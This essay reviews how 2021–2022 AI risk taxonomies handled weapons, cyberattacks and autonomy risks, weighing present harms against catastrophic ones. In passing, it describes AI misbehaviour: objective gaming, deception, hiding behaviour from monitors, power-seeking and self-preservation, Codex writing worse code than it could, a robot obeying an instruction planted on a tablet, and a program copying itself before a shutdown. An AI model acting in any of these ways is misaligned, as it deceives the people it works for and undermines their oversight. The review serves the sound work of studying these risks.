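Part of the trouble was the word itself. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked on AI ethics at Oxford and Cambridge, argue that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate matters:

- how capable an AI system must be before the problem arises;
- when the effects on society will be felt;
- how certain and well understood they are;
- how large they could be.

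Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near on one scale and far on another. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of injustice caused by current algorithms, which could have irreversible effects on inequality. The worst of these effects may be decades away.

DeepMind's taxonomy includes some risks that are distant or uncertain. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a language model may lock in the social norms of one period and hold back change for years. In the entry on jobs, they cite a US government projection that the number of customer service workers will fall by 2029, eight years after they finished the report, and they admit that such effects are hard to forecast. Risks were left out mainly because they would require more capable systems. The size of the possible harm was not a criterion, although other researchers, such as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gave it much more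 weight.

Autonomy risks also differ in how much capability they require, how much evidence there was for them, and how much harm they would do. Gaming an objective requires little capability, and researchers had already seen it happen. Persuading a gatekeeper requires more, and in 2021 that risk was supported mostly by argument. A superintelligence that nobody can control would require vastly more and do by far the most harm. Someone who groups all three under "AI safety" may postpone work on objective gaming because superintelligence is remote.

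Prunkl and Whittlestone warned more than a year before the DeepMind report that researchers were neglecting the next five to ten years, and systems stronger than current ones but far short of superintelligence. The 2022 scope statement leaves the same gap. It covers current models and refers readers to books and papers on AGI and superintelligence, with little on the models in between.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon and so was not a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for concern never assumed that it was coming soon. The real disagreement was over whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, a question that arguments about dates often miss. The DeepMind team could have asked that question about each risk they postponed. For objective gaming, the answer was clearly yes, because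 developers could already study it in a summarising model.

### Applying the "several years" rule from summer 2021

The 2021 rule is vague but testable. "Several years" ordinarily means at least three and perhaps five, so a period starting in summer 2021 would end between summer 2024 and summer 2026. Counting step changes gives a similar date. The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 15 months. If that was one step change, three more at the same pace from summer 2021 would end in spring 2025. Under the rule, a risk that needed only the capabilities of models before then belonged in the taxonomy, at least as an anticipated risk.

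| Risk | What researchers had in summer 2021 | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming an objective | A summarising model that scored well with its automatic judge and badly with people | Include as observed |
| Deceiving people for a better score | Programs that learned to deceive while negotiating | Include; the taxonomy mentions it only in passing |
| Carrying out long computer tasks in unintended ways | Codex, which wrote short programs | Include as anticipated |
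| Persuading a gatekeeper to grant more access | Arguments, but no test on a language model | Uncertain |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | Arguments about far stronger systems | Leave out |

Gaming, in the first row, arises when developers train a language model further to earn a reward. Even if the taxonomy was about language models in their basic form, the ways further training can go wrong were relevant, because Weidinger and colleagues recommended such training in 2022 as a remedy for other harms. They also mentioned that developers can steer a model with additional training objectives.

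The row on long computer tasks depends most on hindsight. By March 2025, according to the research group METR, the best models could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Few people would have predicted that from Codex. Yet Weidinger and colleagues had already written in their entry on cyberattacks that they expected coding tools to work "increasingly autonomously". They could also have concluded from that forecast that a tool working with less supervision has more chances to do something its user did not want.

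Kenton and colleagues imagined an agent persuading a gatekeeper to let it onto the internet. None of these researchers seem to have expected developers to provide access so soon. In December 2021, the month the taxonomy came out, OpenAI published WebGPT, a language model that answered questions using a web browser, which its developers had given it because it improved the answers. Weidinger and colleagues cite WebGPT in the 2022 paper, but they did not revisit the assumption that a language model only writes text.

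Robots fell under the separate exclusion for models that go beyond language, so the "several years" rule did not apply to them. By November 2026, researchers were testing general-purpose AI models as robot controllers. In *LEASH* (2026), a study of safety checks for such robots, Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water. In a simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction the testers had planted on a tablet and picked up a knife instead of the ketchup.

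## Taxonomies that left these risks out

DeepMind's team at least told readers that it had set some risks aside, and where to read about them. Four other documents have no heading for weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that act on their own. Two are 2021 papers, one by Bender and colleagues on the size of language models and one by Dinan and colleagues on chatbots. The other two are from 2022. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, by Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, reviews earlier research on harm, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, by Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, is a guide for people who build tests. Both 2022 papers do mention weapons briefly.

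| Document | Subject | Main categories | Nearest mention of these risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Costs of ever larger language models | Environmental and financial cost; unexamined training data; misdirected research; harm from fluent text | One paragraph on misuse, mainly extremist recruitment |
| Dinan and colleagues | Harmful replies from chatbots | Instigator, yea-sayer and impostor effects | "Malicious misuse" as one uncertainty about future use |
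| Shelby and colleagues | Harms of algorithmic systems in general | Representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social system harms | "Weapons of war" in passing; cyberattacks as the subject of someone else's taxonomy |
| Rauh and colleagues | What to specify when testing for harmful text | Definition of the harm; representation, allocation and capability; single or cumulative harm; context; recipient; demographic groups | Weapons research as an example of harm to society |

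### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender and colleagues wanted their field to ask whether the benefits of ever larger language models outweighed the drawbacks, and they began with energy. They cite an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one language-processing model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues ask whether people in the Maldives, which may be mostly under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language.

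Bender and colleagues are also concerned that training text represents a narrow range of people. GPT-2's developers collected pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering could narrow the range further. The developers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which also removed some of what gay and transgender people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document.

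The title comes from Bender and colleagues' account of meaning. When people talk, each has something to convey and a rough idea of what the other knows. A language model's training text contains only the words, so the model strings them together according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". They call such a model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to finding a person behind a text.

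Many of the harms in the paper follow from that habit. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Bender and colleagues point out that in a longer passage, a large model's fluency could hide signs of a mistranslation.

The paper discusses deliberate misuse in one paragraph. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such posts to make newcomers feel they were among many like-minded people, and some recruits might commit violence. The paragraph's other examples are term papers and social media bots.

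"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes closest to discussing weapons in a sentence about users who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as how to avoid tax. Bender and colleagues suppose that these users would know the answer wasn't credible but might still use it for clues about the training data, to improve their own searches.

### Three kinds of chatbot failure

Dinan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook or Heriot-Watt University, named two of their three effects after earlier chatbots. The instigator effect is also called the Tay effect, after a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 for producing offensive language. The yea-sayer effect is named after ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements back into questions. The third, the impostor effect, occurs when a system gives advice it is not competent to give. In the paper's example, a test participant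 tells Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid, and asks how many drinks are safe that evening. Siri sets an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concludes that drinking is fine until then. The researchers who ran the test judged that this could have been fatal.

To test for the instigator effect, Dinan and colleagues gave five chatbots 180 messages in each of four settings, from pleasant small talk to deliberate provocation. They checked the replies with a list of offensive words and two automatic classifiers. On small talk, at least one of these tools flagged between 1% and 13% of replies, depending on the chatbot. On openly abusive messages, the figure reached 44% for the chatbot DialoGPT.

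One exchange in their examples is close to a weapons question. A person talks about poisoning a woman with a chemical and mentions having acids available, and Facebook's BlenderBot advises against it and suggests talking to her. The tools correctly flagged nothing. If BlenderBot had given a recipe, a classifier might have marked it as unsuitable for a friendly chat. But none of the tools could tell whether a recipe would work, and so whether it would help a poisoner.

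Dinan and colleagues also list topics outside their scope, including privacy leaks, energy use and users' attachment to chatbots, but they don't list weapons or cyberattacks. This was a sensible limit for chatbots built to make small talk, since the larger BlenderBot they tested had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. They were open to speculation, and suggest that researchers ask, "How would a science fiction author turn your research into a dystopian story?"

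### A review of what researchers called "harm"

Shelby and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted to give people who build products a shared vocabulary for harm. They cover language models alongside search engines, recommendation systems and software that analyses faces.

They used a scoping review, which maps what researchers have written on a subject. They searched a large index of computing research for eight phrases, among them "algorithmic harm", "AI harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm", and found 85 articles after removing duplicates. Following up citations and searching the publications of NGOs and professional bodies added 125 more. They excluded 38, which left 172. They then labelled every harm described in these sources and sorted the labels into groups, going through the sorting three times, until they had five types:

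- **Representational harms:** the stereotyping and demeaning that DeepMind's taxonomy also covers. In one study, online adverts with the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for names associated with Black people.
- **Allocative harms:** what the DeepMind team call allocational harm, in areas such as housing, jobs and medical care.
- **Quality-of-service harms:** a system works worse for some groups. Speech recognition software got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
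- **Interpersonal harms:** a system damages relations between people, for example by helping a stalker or exposing private information.
- **Social system harms:** damage builds up across a society, in its politics, culture, economy, environment or shared knowledge.

The phrase "weapons of war" appears in a sentence on political harms, listed with the erosion of human rights and the surveillance of people of color. Shelby and colleagues have no category for attacks on computer systems, although they cite a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI and a taxonomy of the damage cyberattacks do, and take their description of cultural harm from a report on cyber harm.

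The search terms Shelby and colleagues used probably explain much of why their taxonomy has no weapons category. Security researchers tend to write about threats, attacks and exploits, so a search for "algorithmic harm" would miss much of their work. Shelby and colleagues also searched for "allocative harm" and "representational harm" because those terms dominated the machine learning literature, and later reported strong agreement among researchers on both. The agreement was real, but a search for those phrases was likely to find it. The missing category therefore reflects what one research community had been discussing under the name of harm, not a judgement that weapons were unimportant.

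The taxonomy also sorts harms mainly by who suffers and how, rather than by cause. If someone used a language model to help make a poison, the deaths would count as "diminished health and well-being", a type of interpersonal harm. The taxonomy's example of this type is a woman who keeps seeing adverts for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. This arrangement can help a product team think about people they might have overlooked, but it is much less useful to someone trying to prevent a poisoning, who needs to know which step the model made easier.

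The heading "loss of agency or control" covers people's personal autonomy, not the autonomy of AI systems. Its example is a photo app that shows someone a picture of their dead mother while they are at work.

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that a review may find little research on the harms of new kinds of system, "for example, code generation". Code generation was the ability most relevant to cyber risk, and a review of published harms was bound to cover its harms late.

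### Weapons in a guide to testing

Rauh and colleagues worked at DeepMind, and several of them, including Laura Weidinger, had also written DeepMind's taxonomy. Their paper lists six things to specify when designing a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. One is context, which they illustrate with the example "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence sounds like a threat on its own, so a test that scores single sentences would score it incorrectly.

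Another is the recipient of the harm. A text can harm the people it is about, the people who read it, or someone who appears to have written it. It can also harm society without referring to anyone in particular, "e.g., if an LM were used for weapons research". The paper appeared in 2022, the same year the DeepMind team dropped weapons from the cyber entry in their taxonomy. At least some of the team still had the risk in mind, but they used it here as an illustration in a paper about something else.

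When Rauh and colleagues applied their scheme to 17 existing benchmarks, they recorded whether each concerned harm to the subject, reader or author of a text, but they had no category for harm to society. They explain that benchmarks usually measure something narrow, such as whether a text supports a conspiracy theory, and cannot show whether such texts undermine democracy. A weapons test would have the same problem, since many further steps separate a correct answer about chemistry from an attack.

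Rauh and colleagues also distinguish harm done by a single output, such as a slur, from harm that appears only across many outputs, such as a habit of assuming that doctors are men. Weapons advice would be a single-output harm, because one good answer could be enough. Only four of the 17 benchmarks measured harm in single outputs. Rauh and colleagues considered including severity and frequency but preferred characteristics that applied to many harms and helped people avoid common mistakes in test design. This made the guide easier to use, but it also meant that the six characteristics don't distinguish an insult from instructions for a nerve agent.

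### Reasons for leaving these risks out

One reason people give for defending this emphasis is that AI is already harming identifiable people. Bender and colleagues ask for research that centres on the people a technology is likely to hurt, and Shelby and colleagues give priority, where they can, to harms as marginalised communities describe them. This has a practical advantage as well as a moral one, because people who have been harmed can help fix the problem. A Black speaker whose words the software keeps getting wrong can explain what goes wrong and say whether a repair has helped. But a method that starts from victims' accounts cannot identify a new kind of harm, such as a new form of attack, until it has hurt someone.

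Another reason is that many systems do harm because they don't work, as Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They wrote that policymakers and ethicists too often assume a product works and go straight to asking whether its use is ethical. Some products attempt impossible tasks, such as reading a person's criminality from their face. Others have design faults, fail in conditions their makers did not foresee, or never had the abilities advertised. Governments and companies use them anyway, and people lose benefits or go to jail as a result. If this is the usual way AI does harm, a taxonomy should start with these failures rather than with what very capable systems might do.

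This argument works well for hiring software and welfare algorithms, but less well for malicious use, where the danger increases as the system gets better. It may even support including autonomy risk. An AI agent that deletes a company's records while trying to finish its task has failed, and Raji and colleagues' category of unforeseen interactions would cover some such failures.

Critics also object that talk of powerful AI exaggerates what the systems can do and so helps the companies selling them. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the term to a 1955 funding proposal and argues that it has been a marketing term ever since, because it makes protein-folding software, chess programs and chatbots sound like a single thing that can learn anything. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender translates what companies mean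 by AI as "venture capitalists, please give us money". It also reports that Bender is more concerned about immediate risks than about harm to humanity as a whole.

A related suspicion is that predictions of doom are a form of advertising. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, the podcast host Duran (2026) introduces an interview with Gebru by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" is a marketing scheme for gaining resources and power. Companies do have reasons to make their products sound powerful, but their claims may still be true, and testing the products is the way to find out.

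Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", combined several of these arguments in March 2023, in a reply to an open letter that cited their paper. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The four replied that it spread fear and hype about imaginary digital minds and ignored harms already under way, namely the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They held the people and companies that build and deploy the systems responsible, and asked for regulation that would force those companies to be open about what they do.

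The first harm on that list is missing from the 2021 paper, which doesn't discuss the people who label training data for low pay. Bender now seems to consider exploitative data labour, along with the mass use of creative and intellectual work for training, a major harm that the paper missed, according to AInauten (2026), a news site that summarised an interview with Bender in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The summary doesn't call labour the paper's main omission, though some have read it that way. The concern itself is well documented, since Bender also lists the exploitation of data workers among the harms of pursuing general-purpose AI. The reported addition is another present harm to identifiable people, not weapons or cyberattacks.

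### Whether a system must understand to be dangerous

The parrot comparison encourages the assumption that a program which only imitates language cannot do anything very dangerous. According to AInauten's summary, Bender explained that the comparison was meant for language models that produce text, not for AI in general, and that it was not an insult. The writer and artist Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026.

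"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (Bender et al., 2021) argues that language models are dangerous partly because they produce convincing text without understanding it. That is a good reason not to infer that a model is harmless because it lacks understanding. An extremist recruiter, for example, needs posts that a lonely reader will believe, whether or not the model that wrote them has beliefs.

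Bender and colleagues' account of meaning depends on a human reader who is misled by fluent words. A computer cannot be misled in that way, so whether a program opens a locked file depends only on whether the code works. Four months after their paper appeared, OpenAI published its results for Codex, which could already write small working programs. The code Codex might write could be a concern even if it understood none of it.

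Doubts about a model's understanding matter more where mistakes have serious consequences. A model that can't check its text against the world will get things wrong. A programmer can run the code and discard what fails, but a chemist following bad instructions may lose weeks of work or be injured. In 2021, unreliable answers were a better reason to discount weapons risk than cyber risk. They weren't a complete reason, because a bad answer can still lead someone to a good source, as the remark about "dangerous knowledge" implies.

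Bender has since made the more careful objection that companies infer broad abilities, such as reasoning, from scores on a limited set of tests. Bender argues that such claims are unsupported unless someone can explain how the system produces the right answers, and that testers may be seeing reasoning in what is really a model of which words tend to follow which. This is a good reason not to treat a high score on a biology exam as proof that a model could help make a pathogen. The objection is much weaker when the test is the harmful task itself. A model that can break into a realistic practice network is a threat to similar real networks, whether or not what it does counts as reasoning.

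Word choice also matters for autonomy risk. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and assigning agency to those people rather than the system. This helps keep companies responsible for their products. But autonomy risk concerns what software does when nobody has asked for it, which a description of people's intentions alone will omit. A sentence such as "the operator ordered a shutdown, and the program copied itself to another machine first" describes that behavior without treating the software as a person. The operator's company is still responsible, and engineers can see what they have to prevent.

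### The distraction argument

The March 2023 reply also depends on the claim that people who worry about an AI catastrophe will worry less about the harms AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. All then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

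The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. Participants in all the groups were considerably more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence about public opinion just after reading some headlines, but most versions of the distraction argument are about how institutions use limited money and time. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could be very worried about everything, while a foundation with ten million dollars or a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. A few headlines are also a weak stand-in for years of news coverage and lobbying. Testing the argument where it is most plausible would be hard, because researchers would have to follow grants, staff and draft laws over several years and work out what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe.

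Bender and colleagues had already made a similar argument about research in 2021, when they complained that getting large models to beat language tests took time away from work on better methods and on languages with less data. The complaint is reasonable because researchers' time is limited, but it applies to any choice of subject, including the choice to measure stereotypes rather than test whether a model can write malware.

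Shelby and colleagues warn that a taxonomy, including their own, can "divert attention away from other possible harms" unless the people using it keep thinking critically. Lists of catastrophic risks and lists of discriminatory harms may each distract people from the other. Distraction from weapons risks may be harder to notice, because a product team that has worked through all five types of harm in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy will feel that it has been thorough.

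The two groups sometimes want the same thing. The pause letter called for watermarks, hidden marks that identify text and images as machine-made. Bender and colleagues had suggested watermarking synthetic text two years earlier, and they said in their reply to the letter that they still agreed.

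## The case for putting catastrophic hazards at the centre

Some AI safety researchers started from the worst possible outcomes and prioritized problems by how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could recover from it. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, led two papers that set out this position in 2021 and 2022.

### A research agenda from September 2021

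*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists problems for machine learning (ML) researchers to work on, under four headings that describe kinds of work rather than kinds of harm. It came out after the DeepMind team had finished their taxonomy but before they published it. It emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks", where a long-tail risk is a rare event with very large effects.

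| Area | Aim | Where weapons, cyber and autonomy risks appear |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Systems that keep working during rare events and deliberate attacks | Malware that attackers alter to get past a detector |
| Monitoring | Noticing hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities | Research on new weapons; cyberattacks; bomb instructions; models that hide their behaviour from a monitor |
| Alignment | Systems whose goals match human values | Self-preservation and power-seeking as unintended goals |
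| Systemic safety | Using ML to make a system's surroundings safer | Automated attacks on targets such as power grids |

Hendrycks and colleagues give weapons and power-seeking very little space. They list help with "research on novel weapons" as one item in a sentence about misuse, and mention bomb instructions in a parenthesis beside videos of child exploitation and tips for evading the law. Power-seeking gets half a sentence. Cybersecurity has its own subsection, where they argue that hacking takes specialised skill, and that a model trained further to hack could put it within reach of many more people. They call the severity of this risk "speculative", but add that neural networks were quickly learning to write code while very few researchers were using them for defence.

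In 2021 the safety researchers said little more about weapons than the DeepMind team did, but the two groups differed over what to do about hazards that nobody had seen yet. GPT-3 had picked up arithmetic without specific training, and users of an image generator found out only after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine", the name of a video game engine, to a request made the pictures much better. Because developers might not know what their own models could do, Hendrycks and colleagues urged large research groups to begin "scanning models for numerous potential and as yet unobserved capabilities", especially hazardous ones. They wanted tests that would discover new risks, whereas DeepMind's team recommended tests for risks that somebody had already observed. Nearly two years later, Toby Shevlane and colleagues published a fuller plan for testing dangerous capabilities.

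In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues score each problem for importance, neglect and tractability. A problem gets one mark for importance if progress on it would reduce the risk of catastrophes, two if it would directly reduce the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and three if those are among the more plausible ones. Finding hidden abilities in models gets three marks and cybersecurity gets two. Work on stereotypes would be unlikely to get any, because even the lowest mark requires a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues say they strongly support research on fairness, privacy and ethics, but leave it out as beyond their scope. The DeepMind team had already left out superintelligence on the same grounds.

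Hendrycks and colleagues also give engineering reasons for starting safety work early. A 1984 report for the US Department of Defense estimated that developers make about 75% of a system's most critical safety decisions early in development. The Internet's designers built an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made it secure. Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators usually act after such a disaster, so at best they prevent later ones.

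The 75% figure may not apply to language models, because a developer can retrain a model more easily than a manufacturer can redesign an aircraft. The argument about regulators is stronger, especially if the first disaster might be unrecoverable.

### Permanent catastrophes

The second paper is about that kind of disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain how to analyse existential risks, or x-risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They posted it in June 2022, the month of DeepMind's conference version. It lists eight "speculative" hazards:

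- **Weaponization:** people use AI to make or run highly destructive weapons.
- **Enfeeblement:** people hand so much over to machines that they can no longer govern themselves.
- **Eroded epistemics:** disinformation and persuasive systems leave people less able to reason and decide together.
- **Proxy misspecification:** a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people value, at the expense of the real thing.
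- **Value lock-in:** a powerful group uses AI to make its own values permanent.
- **Emergent functionality:** abilities or goals appear that nobody planned.
- **Deception:** a system misleads people because doing so helps it reach its goal.
- **Power-seeking:** a system gains power because power is useful for almost any goal.

Some of these are extreme versions of entries in the DeepMind taxonomy, which also covers disinformation, censorship and the locking in of social norms. The two groups often described the same process but differed in how far they traced its consequences.

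Hendrycks and Mazeika class cyberattacks as weaponization, along with AI that beats humans in aerial combat and proposals to give AI control of nuclear weapons. They argue that one malevolent person could be enough to cause massive harm, and that a thief could spread a powerful AI system by copying and pasting it, which is impossible with a warhead.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument about power-seeking is more theoretical. Money, computers and influence help an agent achieve whatever it is trying to do, so for many tasks it has a reason to acquire them and to stop people taking them away. They cite a mathematical result that optimal policies tend to seek power. An optimal policy always chooses the best possible action for its goal, and no language model in 2022 came close to that. The result gave researchers a reason to look for power-seeking in trained models, but it was not evidence that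 they would find it.

To compare hazards, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a formula from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika express risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by people's ability to cope afterwards. The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. In a chemical plant, managers can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from a town, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, so Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is "limitlessly great".

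If every permanent catastrophe carries an unlimited risk, the formula cannot rank one above another and gives a far-fetched catastrophe the same priority as a likely one. Multiplying by probability, the method suggested for adding risks together, does not solve this, because any fraction of an unlimited amount is still unlimited.

They have a better argument about reliability, which they measure in "nines". A system that works with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. A civilisation with a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year will last 100 years on average, and one more nine would raise that to 1,000. For most products, more reliability eventually isn't worth the cost. But when a failure can happen only once, each extra nine makes the expected future ten times longer, at least until some other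 danger becomes the main threat.

### How the assumed probability changes the order

Ranking harms by severity alone would put any imaginable catastrophe above injuries that actually happen, so most people also want to know how likely each harm is. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

Suppose scammers use a language model to steal $50 each from 2 million people every year, so the expected harm from scams is $100 million a year. Someone might also use the model to bring down a national power grid, which would cost $1 trillion.

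| Assumed yearly probability of the grid attack | Expected harm per year | Compared with the scams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Ten times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | One tenth as large |

Two people could agree about the scams and the cost of a blackout and still rank the two harms in opposite orders if they disagreed about the model's uplift. If attackers already had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the model, and the model raised it to 1.1 in 1,000, the model would add only 1 in 10,000, which would make the two harms equal again.

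The example is easier than the real problem because both harms cost money. There is no agreed way to decide how many demeaning sentences are as bad as one death. If the disaster were human extinction, and s included everyone who would otherwise have lived, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it could outweigh the scams. Evidence about the probability would then hardly affect the ranking, which is one reason people distrust such calculations.

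### Where the probabilities came from

Hendrycks and Mazeika, citing a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and a survey of AI researchers, say that some estimates put existential risk from AI at a single-digit percentage "over the next century". A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which would be enough to put catastrophic hazards first.

A critic could reply that these numbers had no empirical basis in 2021. An insurer can estimate the chance of a flood from records of past floods, but there were no records of AI catastrophes. A survey of experts measures what experts believe, and they may all be guessing. The ranking in the example above depends on whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and nobody had data that could distinguish between the two.

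OpenAI's safety work supports this reply. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe how they assessed the dangers of Codex. They concede that quantitative data were not always available for such a new system, so they estimated probabilities by judgement, using what they knew of its abilities.

"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" adapted a US military safety standard, which gives each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Malicious groups using Codex to help build an aerospace or weapons system scored 1E, which is acceptable if managers review it. Biased code, such as a program that assumes everyone is either male or female, scored 2B, which means "unacceptable; stop operations and rectify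 immediately". The weapons hazard was in the worst class for severity but still ranked below bias, because Codex could write only short, tightly specified programs.

This is the best support from the time for the taxonomists' priorities, but a small change in the ratings would have overturned it. If Khlaaf and colleagues had moved weapons from "improbable" to "occasional", two steps up the likelihood scale, weapons would have been rated as unacceptable as bias. A single death is also enough for class 1, the top severity class, so one death and a war get the same severity score. Khlaaf and colleagues also suggest that limiting how fast people can use Codex would reduce the severity of the weapons hazard from catastrophic to major, but they don't explain why a weapon built more slowly would do less damage.

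Critics who leave a catastrophic hazard off a list because its probability is unknown are in practice treating that probability as very low, with no more data than people who treat it as high. In 2021 nobody could measure every step from a model to a disaster, but developers could test whether a model was able to do the harmful task, and OpenAI had started to.

### The evidence in print

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early forecast of malicious use, drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. That period ran until early 2023 and so included both versions of the DeepMind taxonomy.

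Brundage and colleagues explain how AI could ease the trade-off attackers usually face between reach and quality. A criminal can send millions of crude emails cheaply, or research one victim and write a convincing personal message, known as spear phishing. Software that did the research and writing could make spear phishing cheap too, so more people could afford to do it and smaller targets would become worthwhile. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote personalised tweets and got a high rate of clicks on its links. DeepMind's entry on scams uses much the same reasoning about the cost of human labour.

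The chapter on physical attacks in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is about drones and other robots, and one of its invented scenarios has a cleaning robot carrying a bomb to a finance minister. The report leaves unintended harm to the AI safety literature, so it does not cover autonomy risk. Brundage and his coauthors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although an outsider might not be able to tell. Even so, they had noticed that researchers on AI and society paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias than to deliberate attacks.

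In July 2021, the Codex paper added modest tests of the model on parts of a cyberattack. Chen and colleagues found that Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could write components for them. It did poorly at writing code to break into databases but easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a folder, which ransomware does before demanding payment. It was worse than even basic scanning tools at finding security flaws. The team also consulted professional threat analysts and monitored online forums, where they found enthusiasm for code-writing models but no discussion of using them for malware.

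Chen and colleagues judged from this that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". They expected stronger models to change that, and warned that usage limits and abuse monitoring might not keep up. The DeepMind entry repeats their suggestion about polymorphic malware but omits the test results, from which readers would have learned how far away the danger was and what to measure next.

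The same paper contains evidence relevant to autonomy risk. When a user's code had subtle mistakes, Codex wrote worse code than it could, even if the user asked for correct code, and the gap was wider in larger models. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment because the model could do what the user wanted but didn't. They thought it unlikely to cause significant harm yet, but expected the problem to get worse as models improved.

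In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* how they had taken an AI system for designing drugs, which normally avoided toxic molecules, and changed it to favour them. It proposed a large number of molecules that it predicted would be highly poisonous, including known chemical weapons. The team did not make any of them. Because experts were using a specialised model of molecules, the experiment could not show whether a general language model such as GPT-3 would help a novice. It did show how little a team might need to change to make a beneficial system dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the experiment as evidence of weaponization, though their appendix wrongly credits it to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

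### What the taxonomists could have known

The table sorts these publications by whether the DeepMind team could have used them. Hendrycks's two teams revised their papers after posting them, so some sentences in them may be months newer than the dates given here.

| Available to the DeepMind team | Publication | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Before they finished the report in summer 2021 | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Reasoned forecasts of AI-assisted attacks, with no documented case |
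| | Kenton and colleagues, March 2021 | Deception and manipulation by language agents |
| | Chen and colleagues, July 2021 | Tests showing little help with malware; measured misalignment |
| Before the June 2022 version | Hendrycks and colleagues, September 2021 | A proposal to test for abilities nobody had observed |
| | Urbina and colleagues, March 2022 | Toxic molecules from a drug-design system |
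| Too late for both | Hendrycks and Mazeika, June 2022 | Eight hazards that could lead to permanent catastrophe |
| | Khlaaf and colleagues, July 2022 | Weapons rated catastrophic but improbable for Codex |

At least some of the taxonomists had easy access to the opposing view. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report, also co-wrote the GPT-3 workshop summary and both OpenAI analyses of Codex. Hendrycks and colleagues thank Jonathan Uesato, who co-wrote the DeepMind taxonomy, for feedback on their agenda.

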